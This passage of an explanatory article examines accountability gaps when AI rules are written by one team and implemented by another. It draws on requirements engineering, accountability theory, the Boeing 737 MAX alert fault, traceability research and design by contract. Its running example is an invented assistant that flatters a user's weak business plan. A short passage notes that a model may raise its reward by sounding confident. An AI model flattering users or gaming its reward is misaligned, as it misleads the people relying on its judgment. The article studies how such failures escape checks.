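# Accountability gaps when AI specification and implementation are split across teams

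## What is being split, and what does accountability require?

Organisations that build AI often divide the work between people who state what a system should do and people who make the system do it. For example, a policy team writes rules for a chatbot and a research team trains it, a carmaker orders perception software from a supplier, or a standards committee publishes a document and volunteers write code to match. An accountability gap exists when the system misbehaves and no party has the duty, information and authority needed to answer for it. Most of the vocabulary for analysing these gaps predates today's AI and comes from software engineering, public administration and moral philosophy.

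Suppose a company wants its assistant to give people honest opinions of their work. One team writes the rule "The assistant must not flatter users." A second team trains the model, partly on ratings that people gave to sample answers. A third team tests it with poems and student essays, and the model passes. Some months later, a user submits a weak business plan, the assistant calls it brilliant, and the user borrows money because of that. The policy team can truthfully say that it wrote a rule against flattery, the training team that the model passed the tests, and the test team that nobody asked it to test business plans.

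### Two kinds of checking

The rule about flattery is a specification, which is a statement of what a system should do, written so that others can build and test against it. The implementation is what the second team makes to meet the specification, and it may be code, a trained model or both. The test team also needs an oracle, which is whatever determines whether an output is correct, such as a reference program, a proof checker, a rubric or a person. The oracle is trivial for a sorting routine, but it is most of the difficulty in testing for flattery, because somebody has to decide how much praise a middling poem deserves.

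Verification checks that the implementation meets the specification. Validation checks that an implementation that meets the specification gives people what they need. NASA's systems engineering handbook ties verification to proof that a product can meet each "shall" statement, and validation to the product's intended purpose in its intended environment. For example, an assistant that called every piece of work mediocre would pass verification against a strict test for flattery, but it would fail validation because it would be no use to a writer choosing between two drafts.

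The word "correct" obscures this difference. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) points out that it can mean either faithful to a specification or consistent with the norms of the setting. A developer can therefore call a system correct while a critic calls it wrong, even though they agree on every fact about what it did.

### From a need to a program

In the 1990s, software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out what has to hold between a need and a specification. Their example in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995) is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo entrance. They use "requirement" to mean a description of how the world should be, and "specification" to mean a description of only how the machine should behave where it meets the world.

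One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer cannot act on that directly, because no signal reaches it when a visitor enters. It does receive a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. To get any further, the engineer needs two facts about the turnstile itself: pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Now a specification can stay within what the computer senses and controls. The computer keeps the barrier locked whenever pushes have caught up with coins (and must lock it before the next visitor can push). It follows that

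$$\text{entries} \le \text{pushes} \le \text{coins}$$

where the mechanism guarantees the first inequality and the software guarantees the second. The general form is

$$W, S \vdash R$$

in which $W$ stands for the domain assumptions, $S$ for the specification and $R$ for the requirement. The symbol between them, which logicians happen to call a turnstile, means that $R$ follows from $W$ and $S$ together. Zave dates the mature framework to a 1997 paper with Jackson, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", and Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". A second, matching step joins the program to the specification: the program $P$, running on a machine $M$, must behave as $S$ describes, or $M, P \vdash S$.

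If two children squeeze through on one push, the zoo loses a fare because a statement in $W$ is false. The software still does exactly what $S$ describes, and a programmer could prove that it does.

The zoo's other requirement is that anyone who has paid may enter. Jackson and Zave observe that no machine can guarantee this, since a police cordon might stop the visitor, so they narrow the requirement to the machine not preventing entry. This decision determines what the builder is accountable for, but a customer who read only the finished program would not learn that anyone had made it.

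By Jackson and Zave's standard, "must not flatter users" is still a requirement rather than a specification, because a specification may mention only things the machine has access to. The model can read the business plan, but flattery is praise beyond what the plan deserves, and the conversation doesn't state what it deserves. Someone has to replace merit with signs that a model can use. In the invented case, nobody was assigned that job. The training team did it without noticing when it chose whose ratings to train on, and the test team did it again, perhaps differently, when it wrote its rubric.

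The training and test teams can check the step from program to specification, but only partly for a trained model. For ordinary code, they can argue from $P$ to $S$ using the defined meaning of the programming language. A model's weights have no comparable definition, so most of the evidence comes from sampling its behaviour. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *What's my role?*. They cannot exhaustively test the tool they are developing to predict complications of type 2 diabetes, because no formal specification of the required behaviour exists.

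The policy team can check whether $R$ would follow if $W$ were true, but that check doesn't establish whether $W$ is true. In the flattery case, $W$ includes the assumption that people who rate answers mark down undeserved praise. The training team holds the ratings and is best placed to find out that they don't, but the policy team would have to rewrite the rule. The users who know what happens to business plans are on neither team. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of the research literature, reports that validating requirements depends heavily on this kind of knowledge. When the work is split, nobody is responsible for the domain assumptions unless somebody is explicitly given the job. NASA's software engineering rules give it to the project manager, who must validate the requirements so that the software performs as intended where the customer uses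 it.

### Accountability as a relationship

Naming an owner is only a start, because "accountable" has at least two meanings. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which someone can call an actor to account. An outsider can check whether the mechanism exists without first deciding what counts as good conduct.

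*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences need only be possible, and they need not be formal punishments. Bovens avoided the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress without any power to punish. He also argues that transparency is not enough, since publishing information does not commit any particular body to examining it. A laboratory that posts its flattery rule and test scores online is transparent, but by this definition it is accountable only if some forum can question it, it has to reply,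 and it may face consequences.

Splitting the work weakens accountability mostly at the questioning stage. When the forum asks the training team why the assistant praised the plan, the team gives an answer about ratings. When the forum asks why a high rating counted as honesty, it learns that another team wrote the rule. Each team can fully explain its own conduct, but no one can explain the assistant's conduct, which prompted the questions. Part of Kroll's remedy is to keep records of how a system was created and how it ran that the overseer can trust. He adds that records achieve little if nobody reads or acts on them.

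### Four senses of "responsible"

Much confusion after an accident comes from using the word "responsibility" in several senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues adapt a classification of these senses by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and give conditions for each in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023).

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. An actor has it if its contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. In the flattery case, the vague rule, the generous ratings and the narrow test were all plausibly such contributions. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues say these should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. On their account, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties.

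An actor is morally responsible for a result only if they helped cause it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. They are to blame only if they also fell short of a duty or a general standard of care. Legal liability follows different rules, and an employer can be liable for harm it did not cause.

Dividing the work tends to leave knowledge and control, two conditions for moral responsibility, with different teams. The policy team may have foreseen flattery but had no control over training, while the training team had control but may not have known what the rule was for. This does not excuse everyone, because a team that could have asked and didn't has a weak claim to ignorance, and the general standard of care applies even where no one assigned a specific duty.

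Causal responsibility and legal liability clearly diverged after an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Ryan and colleagues compared the causes in the accident findings with the legal outcomes. The safety driver was distracted. Uber had done little to monitor driver attention, had analysed the risks of its experimental system poorly, had deactivated an automated braking system and had a weak safety culture. State and federal oversight was also limited. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable, and it settled the civil case, so no court examined the other causes. The crash isn't evidence about separating specification from implementation, but it shows that a harm can have many more causes than people who answer for them.

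### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made it the first of four barriers to accountability in computing, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the levels at which she saw the problem operate. Companies produce software without making any one person responsible for all the decisions. Separate groups, some of them outside the company, write separate modules. Finished systems depend on other systems, which may be unreliable. When hardware is involved, investigators may be unable to tell whether the code, the machine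 or the interface between them was at fault.

Machine learning divides development among more people. Cooper and colleagues describe one group formulating the task and handing it to another that chooses the model and training method, often starting from a pre-trained component that many people helped build. They regard tracing harm through these contributions as a technical challenge that engineers can address.

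Kroll's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a routine crashed while converting a number to a format too small to hold it. The routine was needed only before lift-off, to keep the rocket balanced on the ground. The guidance software then steered on bad data until the rocket broke up, with direct losses of about $370 million. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and managers could each have exposed the fault. None did, in Kroll's account, because each function attended to its own framing of its part, and afterwards no individual or team bore direct responsibility. Kroll doubts that this was necessarily a failure of accountability, since the European Space Agency clearly answered for the loss and engineering practice changed. He also thinks the diffusion of responsibility was avoidable, for instance by making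 leaders explicitly responsible across functions.

### Where a gap can open

In a system that one party specifies and another builds, there are four points to watch.

The earliest gap is between the need and the specification, where the author writes a rule that would not help even if the implementer followed it perfectly. The zoo's lost fare is an example.

The training team then implements the specification and has to decide the cases its rules don't settle. For example, a rule against flattery may not make clear whether the AI can tell a nervous beginner that a first attempt shows promise. Someone on the team will decide, perhaps only by keeping or deleting a batch of examples, and the specification's author may never hear of it.

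When different teams build and test a system, the test oracle (the standard for judging whether an output is correct) introduces another interpretation of the rule. If the testers use the trainers' interpretation, they will tend to miss what the trainers missed, which calls into question how independent the checker is from the builder. If they interpret the rule themselves, a failed test may mean only that the two teams understood one sentence differently, and someone needs the authority to decide which team was right.

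Finally, after testing, the policy team may relax its rule for children, the training team may retrain the model for an unrelated reason, or a supplier may update a component. The old test result then applies to a pairing of rule and model that no longer exists. Even if every decision was reasonable, nobody has checked the current pair.

Ryan and colleagues offer a list of prompts for reviewing who does what, which applies to all of these points. Reviewers ask whether a task is missing, misassigned, duplicated, badly timed, or assigned to someone who already has too much to do. Duplication can leave a task undone, because two teams with the same task can each leave it to the other.

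### The forms a split takes, and the case for it

How hard these gaps are to close depends on who writes the specification and who implements it. Inside a laboratory, the policy and training teams share an employer, so a manager can order them to talk and settle disputes over meaning. Separate companies have to rely on a contract, and the supplier may keep its data and methods secret. In an open project, whoever writes the specification may have no authority over the volunteers who implement it, and the volunteers may leave. With a coding agent, an AI system that writes software on instruction, the specification can be a single typed request, and the agent can be given the task without taking on any duty. If Porter and colleagues are right about duties, they remain with the people and institutions around the agent, including a person who may not have read the code.

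There are still good reasons to split the work between teams. Outsiders can dispute a written specification, separate from the model, before anyone is hurt. Kroll observes that when engineers leave the details of a rule to a trained system, people don't give that rule even the ordinary scrutiny they give to rules they write themselves. The people who understand what patients or borrowers need are also rarely the people who can train a model, and asking either group to do both jobs would waste its expertise.

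The strongest reason may be that builders are poor judges of their own work. Porter and colleagues give the example of an engineer whose orders to deliver on time conflict with the duty to make the product safe. Ryan and colleagues report that Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands is partly to divide the work further, giving conflicting responsibilities to different bodies and adding others to oversee them. But a separate judge usually knows less than the builder does. This matters because, as Kroll warns, there is no oversight if the party under review can fake compliance.

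## How does a requirement get lost between its author and its implementer?

A reviewer who did not build a system has to learn from records what each part is for. Engineers call the ability to follow those records traceability. Its basic unit is the trace link, a recorded connection between a requirement and either its source or the design, code, data or test that serves it. In the flattery case, the training team would have learned what kind of flattery had hurt people if the rule had been linked to the complaints behind it. With links from the rule to the test items, the policy team would have seen that the items were poems and student essays, with no business plans.

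### Before and after the specification

In *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) drew on empirical studies involving more than 100 practitioners and an evaluation of the support they had. They argued that no single solution was likely because "requirements traceability" covered two problems. Pre-requirements-specification traceability concerns a requirement's life before it enters the specification, including who asked for it and why. Post-requirements-specification traceability concerns what happens when designers, programmers and testers work from the specification. Gotel and Finkelstein found that most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability came from inadequate tracing of requirements back to their origins.

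A requirement can get lost partly because its source is hard to link to. Once a specification exists, a link can join a numbered requirement to a named file or test. Before that, the source may be an interview, a phone call, the minutes of a meeting, or something a customer knew and never mentioned. The people who could record the link also get little from it. Gotel and Finkelstein distinguished the providers, who can create links, from the end users, who need them. An analyst who sat in the meeting already knows why the requirement exists, while a programmer who joins two years later doesn't know and can no longer create the link.

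Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, reviewed 67 papers and interviewed ten practitioners from five companies about the benefits of tracing a requirement to its origin. Seven of the ten mentioned finding the origin to get context, clear up an ambiguity or judge how much the requirement mattered. Two mentioned finding a person who could answer questions. Consultants saw more uses than people who worked inside projects, probably because companies tend to call them in after something has gone wrong, when they have to reconstruct the history. Krause and colleagues also report that teams often expect the effort of recording links to exceed the benefit.

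Ten interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and the literature contains little about the damage. In the 67 papers, Krause and colleagues marked 242 passages about problems and challenges but only four about the consequences of tracing origins badly. A well-documented failure is therefore useful, and the best one available comes from aviation.

### An alert that worked on one aircraft in five

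The Boeing 737 MAX has a vane on each side of the flight deck that measures the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. These vanes sometimes fail, so if the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the message "AOA Disagree" should appear on the pilots' display. Boeing made this alert standard on every MAX, but sold the AOA indicator, a dial showing the angle itself, as an option. Fewer than 20% of the aircraft it delivered before the first crash had the indicator.

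Boeing specified the alert in a document called a Specification Control Drawing, and a supplier, Rockwell Collins (now Collins Aerospace), wrote the software. The two companies had to agree on whether the alert should work on an aircraft without the optional dial. The US House Transportation Committee reconstructed what happened in its final report on the aircraft (2020).

In January 2014, Boeing and Collins reviewed the software together, which led Boeing to require that the alert depend on the indicator. In June, Collins reviewed the high-level requirements on its own and noticed that the one for displaying the alert did not address this dependency. Collins sent Boeing a change request asking for clarification, as an implementer should. At another joint review in November, Boeing reversed its earlier answer and said the alert should not depend on the indicator. Collins followed the new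 answer in the versions it delivered in January and April 2015.

In May 2015, Boeing reported a different fault. The disagree alert could appear at the same time as the display's "Fail Flag", which appears when a side has no valid angle-of-attack input. The alert made no sense then, because the software was comparing a good reading with a meaningless one. On 14 July, Collins fixed the fault by changing the alert's logic so that the software first checked that the indicator was on display. But this also prevented the alert from ever appearing on an aircraft without an indicator, which was the dependency that Boeing had rejected eight months before.

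Boeing employees retested the software and found that the Fail Flag problem was gone. On 29 July, Boeing closed the problem report and accepted the fix. According to the committee, nobody at Boeing appears to have noticed the side effect for another two years.

Much of the evidence for the 2014–2015 sequence comes from a letter by Collins's attorney, who had an interest in presenting it favorably to Collins. However, the committee also cites the underlying review records, and Boeing later said that the alert was meant to work on every aircraft.

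### The missing link and the missing test

A little logic shows why a competent retest could miss this. Let $D$ mean that the two readings disagree, $V$ that both readings are valid, and $I$ that the aircraft has the indicator. Simplifying somewhat, and writing $\land$ for "and", the conditions for showing the alert were:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{wanted:} &\quad V \land D \\
\text{April 2015:} &\quad D \\
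\text{July 2015:} &\quad I \land V \land D
\end{aligned}
$$

The April version goes wrong when a reading is invalid. The July version goes wrong only when the aircraft has no indicator, and otherwise matches the wanted version in every case. Because the Fail Flag was tied to the indicator, an engineer retesting the flag would naturally use a display that had the indicator, and would find no error there.

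Engineers rerun a regression test after a change to check that earlier behaviour survives. This software needed a test that set up a display without the indicator, supplied two valid readings more than 10 degrees apart for more than 10 seconds, and checked that the alert appeared. Based on the committee's account, the April version should have passed this test and the July version would have failed. The natural time to write it was November 2014, when Boeing answered Collins's question.

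A useful trace link would have connected the alert's display condition to that answer. According to the committee's footnotes, the history was scattered across four records. Boeing's first answer was finding 54 in one peer review, Collins's question was finding 3 in an internal review, Boeing's second answer was finding 7 in another peer review, and the July fix belonged to problem report 195. Both companies therefore had the decision on file. If a link joined finding 7 to the code, nobody seems to have followed it when the code changed.

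The test is the stronger of the two safeguards here. A link helps only if somebody follows it, but a failed test would have stopped the July version even if nobody remembered the November decision. Somebody still had to know about the decision to write the test, though, and a later engineer who saw it fail would need the link to learn that the odd-looking case was deliberate.

### What Boeing did when it knew

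The FAA, the US aviation regulator, certified the MAX in March 2017. In August, three months after airlines began flying it, Boeing's tests showed that the alert worked only on aircraft with the indicator. Boeing sent Collins a new problem report. It also concluded in an internal review that the missing alert did not reduce safety and that the fix could wait for a software update in 2020, when Boeing expected a new variant, the MAX 10, to enter service. A Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA agreed.

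In October 2017, a Boeing employee argued for a bulletin telling pilots "what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a digest to the airlines, arguing that this was not a safety issue. Boeing prepared the digest but never sent it. It kept delivering aircraft, and in August 2018 it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a manual that described a working alert. By the time Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work.

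Boeing told the committee that the alert gave pilots supplementary information and was never meant to prompt a specific action. Its safety review board decided in December 2018 that the missing alert was not a safety issue, and an FAA board reached the same view in early 2019. The committee accepted that the alert might not count as safety-critical, but it listed the missing alert as one of three missed opportunities to discover a faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft before the fatal flight. Indonesian investigators found that the missing message made the crew less aware of what was wrong. Both findings are weaker than a claim that the defect caused the crash, which the committee did not make.

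The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, wrote in July 2019 that safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft Boeing produced. So Boeing could be right about safety and still be delivering aircraft that did not meet their specification.

In May 2019, after press reports about the alert, Boeing published a statement attributing the problem to the software its supplier had delivered. This was true, but Boeing did not mention that it had once required the dependency, then reversed itself in reply to Collins's question, and later tested and accepted the version that brought the dependency back. That October, Boeing's chief executive told the committee that the company had made a mistake, and its chief engineer for commercial aircraft said he was not sure why Boeing hadn't notified customers.

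Poor traceability helps to explain what happened in July 2015, but not Boeing's delay after August 2017. By then Boeing had a duty to deliver conforming aircraft, knew it was not doing so, and had the authority to order a fix or at least tell the airlines. Boeing was able to answer for the behaviour but chose to wait, so this was not an accountability gap in the sense used here. After the crash, Boeing brought the work forward, sent Collins revised requirements in November 2018, and had a certified update by late February 2019.

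### Whether links help developers

A manager can't judge from one failure whether trace links are worth paying for. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, noted that traceability had become popular even though nobody had published an evaluation of its usefulness. They ran a controlled experiment in which 71 subjects repeated real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with trace links for half of the tasks. The subjects sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would reflect problem-solving rather than programming skill. itemis, a company that sells traceability software, reports that they completed 461 tasks in total.

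With links, the subjects worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The 50% is a relative increase, so if people without links got 40 of 100 tasks right, people with links would get 60 right.

The gain in correctness matters more for accountability than the gain in speed, because a developer who changes the wrong part of a program, or misses a part that also needs changing, creates the kind of fault that Collins created in 2015. The result is good evidence that links help people who are new to a program find their way around it, and most implementers who inherit another team's specification are new to the program.

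The experiment is weaker evidence that a company should invest in links. The subjects did not have to create the links or keep them up to date over several years, so the experiment measures the benefit but leaves out most of the work. A sketch on paper also can't reveal a fault that appears only when the software runs in an unusual configuration. And since the tasks were about maintaining existing software, the percentages are of little use for judging the value of recording where a requirement came from, which Gotel and Finkelstein considered the bigger problem.

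### What links cost and how they go stale

Someone has to create each link and update it when either end changes. If the team that writes the specification benefits from the links while the team that builds the product maintains them, the builders will reasonably make that work their lowest priority. The links then go stale, and a developer who follows a few to the wrong place will stop trusting the rest.

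Software can now do some of the work of linking requirements to tests. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes VNVSPEC, an open-source tool that stores requirements as data next to the code. ("V&V" stands for verification and validation.) Arief and colleagues built it because, in their experience, people maintain the links between user requirements and automated tests by hand, if at all. The tool searches a project for requirement identifiers, links each requirement to the tests that mention it, and can then list the requirements that have no test.

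Every core operation except saving and loading one file format took less than 0.4 seconds on artificial specifications of up to 10,000 requirements. However, people still have to write by hand the links from a user's need to the technical requirements derived from it. In one example, a medical service must not return a diagnosis when image quality is too poor. The team turns this into a requirement that the service abstain whenever a neural network gives the image a blur score above 0.35. Searching the code will connect a test to the blur rule, but it can't reveal why the team used blur as the measure of poor quality or whether a dark, sharp image should also count as poor.

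Arief and colleagues acknowledge that links can go stale in their tool, VNVSPEC. Some older tools, such as Doorstop, mark a link as suspect when its upstream requirement changes, but VNVSPEC does not. Its test results are dated but never expire, so an old result can keep supporting a requirement without warning. The team also applied the tool to its own 36 requirements and found no record of it blocking or reversing a change, so it is unclear how many real defects such a check would catch.

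Requirements tracing probably would not have caught the fault in the Boeing alert without the right test. In July 2015 the code changed but the requirement did not, so a warning triggered by edits to the requirement would not have gone off. The revised code would presumably still have carried the requirement's identifier, so every link would have appeared intact.

### Linking to behaviour that nobody programmed

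In the Boeing case, a link could at least point to a particular condition in the code. A trained model has no line of code that implements "do not flatter", but a team can still link that rule to the things it used to shape and check the behaviour, four of which matter most.

| What the link attaches to | Example for the rule against flattery | What the link leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sample answers that criticise weak work honestly | Whether the model learned honesty or only the style of those samples |
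| Labelling guideline | An instruction to raters to mark down undeserved praise | Whether the raters followed it |
| Reward signal, the score that training pushes the model to raise | A score computed from the ratings | Whether the model can raise the score by other means, such as sounding confident |
| Evaluation | Test prompts and the rubric for judging the answers | How the model behaves on prompts unlike those in the test |

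None of these links reaches a particular weight, meaning one of the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The basic training step shows why. In its simplest form, with $\theta$ for all the weights together, it is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\ell_i$ measures how badly the model did on example $i$, $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$ is the direction in which changing the weights would make that error grow fastest, $n$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The formula averages over the examples before it changes anything. An example about flattery and an example about arithmetic can both pull on the same weight in the same step, and afterwards the weight holds only the sum of all those pulls. The same weight then takes part in producing answers on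 many subjects. Researchers can sometimes find groups of weights that influence a behaviour, but that is a much looser relation than the one between a requirement and the line of code that someone wrote to satisfy it.

When a requirement is linked to a line of code, a reader can check that the line does the job. A link to a thousand training examples records only that somebody intended them to do the job, so an evaluation is needed to find out whether they did.

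*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) shows what useful tracing can look like under these conditions. Its framework uses Zave and Jackson's relation between domain assumptions, specification and requirement, and counts the training data, learned model, decision thresholds and control logic as parts of the specification. When the system breaks a requirement under conditions it should be able to handle, engineers work backwards from the failure to find the obstacle and decide whether to change the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement.

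They tried this in a driving simulator on an automated braking system, which combined a learned pedestrian detector with ordinary braking logic. With weather and clothing contrast held fixed, the detector consistently failed to recognise children confidently enough to trigger the brakes. Bennaceur and colleagues traced this to small apparent size and tried several repairs:

- They replaced the detector with a larger version, which raised a standard accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.55. It also took 28% longer to process an image, and the car still braked too late at short distances.
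- They trained the original detector further on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians. In ordinary weather, collisions in the scenarios that had previously failed fell from 100% to zero.
- They retrained briefly on only 50 examples of failures, which had almost no effect.
- They left the detector alone and changed the braking logic, so that the car began to slow at 30% confidence and braked fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or two runs in 25.

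The links in this case would let an auditor trace the requirement to avoid pedestrians to the obstacle, and from there to the 1,000 examples or the 30% threshold. The threshold is ordinary logic that someone can read and question. The examples worked too, but an auditor could tell that only from the later test runs.

These results come from a few runs of one simplified system in simulation. Bennaceur and colleagues also say they did not separate the effect of their framework from the effect of the repairs, which are standard techniques. Another team might have found the same fixes without the framework, but the framework adds a record of why each fix was made.

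Their study also describes a change much like the July 2015 fix. When they changed the detector's design and thresholds so that it would miss fewer children, the car braked more often when it didn't need to. In conventional software, an engineer can often work out which functions share a condition and retest those. In a trained model, any behaviour may depend on weights that the repair has changed, so retesting only the reported fault is even riskier than it was for Boeing. A team that retrains a model should rerun the evaluations linked to every requirement, including those that seem unrelated to the change.

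### Records written after the fact

Machine-learning teams already write documents that might supply some of these links. A model card describes a model's intended use, performance and limits, and a datasheet does the same for a dataset. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, examined ten of each, more than 1,200 sentences in all. They judged that 83% of the sentences in the average model card, and 88% in the average datasheet, were potentially relevant to requirements. They looked for good examples, so the percentages may be lower for ordinary documents.

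The documents were also repetitive and uneven, mixing broad aims with small implementation details, and Peng and colleagues note that such inconsistency makes tracing harder. They tried to fit the content into Volere, a requirements template with fields for who originated a requirement and how much it matters to the customer, but dropped those fields because the documents so often lacked the information. This information belongs to the half of traceability that Gotel and Finkelstein found weakest in 1994, and three decades later it was largely absent from good machine-learning documentation.

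Requirements derived from a model card also can't show whether anyone asked for something different. One card described a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the exercise turned this into a requirement that the model shall have 1.3 billion parameters. An integrator choosing a component can use that requirement, but the model was bound to meet it because the implementer wrote the description after building the model.

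A team can also wrongly assume that a requirement linked to a model has been checked. VNVSPEC includes adapters that connect requirements to models built with two popular machine-learning libraries. In the version that Arief and colleagues tested, the adapters by default recorded a pass without checking the acceptance criteria, and each project had to supply the real check. A team that missed this would have all its requirements linked and recorded as passed, with no evidence that the model met them.

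### Links that an AI proposes

If people dislike recording links, they might leave the job to a language model. It can read meeting notes, code and test results, including informal material that older tools handled badly. Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI in requirements work in *Reconsidering Requirements Engineering* and expect this to reduce manual effort. They also warn that without enough human oversight, errors in the proposed links may go unnoticed. They give the invented example of a system that links a data encryption requirement to unrelated logging functions. They offer no error rates, so this is a possible risk rather than a measured one.

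A wrong traceability link is harder to notice than a missing one, because a requirement with no link appears on a list of gaps that somebody may investigate, while a requirement with a wrong link appears to have been dealt with. Reviewers should therefore check the links that close the gaps for important requirements, rather than a random sample of all links.

A tool that links requirements to tests should store the links programmers write separately from those a model infers, so that readers can tell them apart. When a programmer types a requirement's identifier into a test, the link records what that person meant the test to check. A link that a model later infers from similar wording is a guess about that intention, though it may well be right.

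Coding agents blur this distinction, since one agent may interpret the request, write the code, write the test and label the test with the requirement it is supposed to check. Arief and colleagues point out that an agent's work is hard to audit without a standard record of how it broke the request down and which tests support each part. If the agent misunderstood the request, its code, test and label can all be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Tracing them back to the person's original request would expose the mistake.

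An AI system with access to both companies' files could plausibly have compared finding 7 with problem report 195 in July 2015, and a capable one might have pointed out that the fix contradicted the decision. It could not have settled whether the fix or the decision should stand, because only Boeing had that authority, and Boeing had already decided the question both ways.

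## Can an interface contract stand in for knowledge of the other team's work?

Boeing and Collins needed to know the history of each other's work because a decision in a joint review changed what Collins's code had to do. Software engineers have long tried to reduce the need for such knowledge. If two teams agree on exactly what passes between their parts, each should be able to build its own part without studying the other's. An interface contract records what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

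### Hiding decisions from the other team

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how to divide a program so that separate groups could work on it with little communication. He defined a module as an assignment of responsibility rather than a piece of code. His example was an indexing program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

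Most programmers would have divided the program by steps, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. But then all the modules use the same tables in memory, so a programmer who changes how the tables store characters has to change every module. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the lines, and the others call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word of line seven. Only the group responsible for that module needs to know how the characters are stored, and it can change the method without telling anyone.

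This is good for accountability, because each decision that is likely to change has one owner. Parnas's evidence was thin, though. His example was an index program that a good programmer could have written in a week or two. The new division had worked in undergraduate projects, and he said his view that it was easier to understand was a subjective judgement. He also found that his own interface mistakenly fixed the order of the rotations. The other modules didn't need that order, and fixing it ruled out a version that produced the rotations already sorted.

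### Whether products copy organisations

Parnas wrote as if a manager could choose the modules first and then assign people to them. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that the way people are organised also shapes the design, and that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. In the popular version, recorded in the Jargon File's *Conway's Law*, four groups working on a compiler will produce a four-pass compiler. Conway also claimed that any way of organising a team rules out some designs, because the people who would have to work them out together have no way to communicate. For example, if the policy team in the flattery case never meets the people who rate answers, it is unlikely to write a rule that accounts for how they rate.

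Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected his paper because he had not proved its thesis. There is now much more evidence. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 empirical studies of whether ties between people, such as a shared employer or workplace, match the technical dependencies in their work. They found that a match was common but not universal in the studies of industries and firms. They argue that it saves attention because people can concentrate on the colleagues whose work affects their own.

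They also think firms in fast-changing industries do better with partial mirroring, where a firm knows about more parts of the product than it makes. If that holds for AI, a laboratory that buys training data should know more about how the supplier produced it than the interface requires.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, proposed writing the terms of an interface into the code. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, compare the result to a contract between companies. A precondition is what the caller must make true before using a routine. A postcondition is what the routine must have made true when it finishes. An invariant is a condition that must hold both before and after every call. For a routine that adds fuel to a tank, the contract might be:

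```
add_fuel (amount)
   require     0 <= amount <= capacity - level
   ensure      level = old level + amount

invariant      0 <= level <= capacity
```

The caller has to check that the tank has room for the fuel. In return, the programmer who writes the routine doesn't have to decide what happens when the tank overflows. Without the first line, each programmer could reasonably leave that check to the other.

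The contract also helps locate a fault. If the precondition is false when the call begins, the fault is in the calling code, but if the precondition was true and the postcondition is false at the end, the fault is in the routine. Hinze, Jeuring and Löh give the example of a function that requires a non-empty list and returns its first element. When a program calls it with an empty list, the error message points to that call.

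### What blame means in a contract system

In 2002, Robert Findler and Matthias Felleisen extended this method to languages in which one piece of code can pass another a function to use later. In *Behavioral Software Contracts* (2002), Findler argued that the producers and consumers of components must agree on how to monitor a contract and assign blame, as well as on each side's obligations.

A function is harder to check than a number, because no program can try every possible input when the function arrives. So the contract system checks the input each time someone calls the function and the output each time it returns, as the textbook chapter *Checking Program Invariants Dynamically* explains. When a check fails, Wadler and Findler assign blame either to the code under contract or to its context.

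An example from *Static contract checking for Haskell* shows how much this can miss. A function $f$ takes another function $g$ and returns $g(1) - 1$. Under the contract, the caller must supply a $g$ that never returns a negative number, and $f$ must then return a number that isn't negative. Suppose the caller supplies $g(x) = x - 1$. Then

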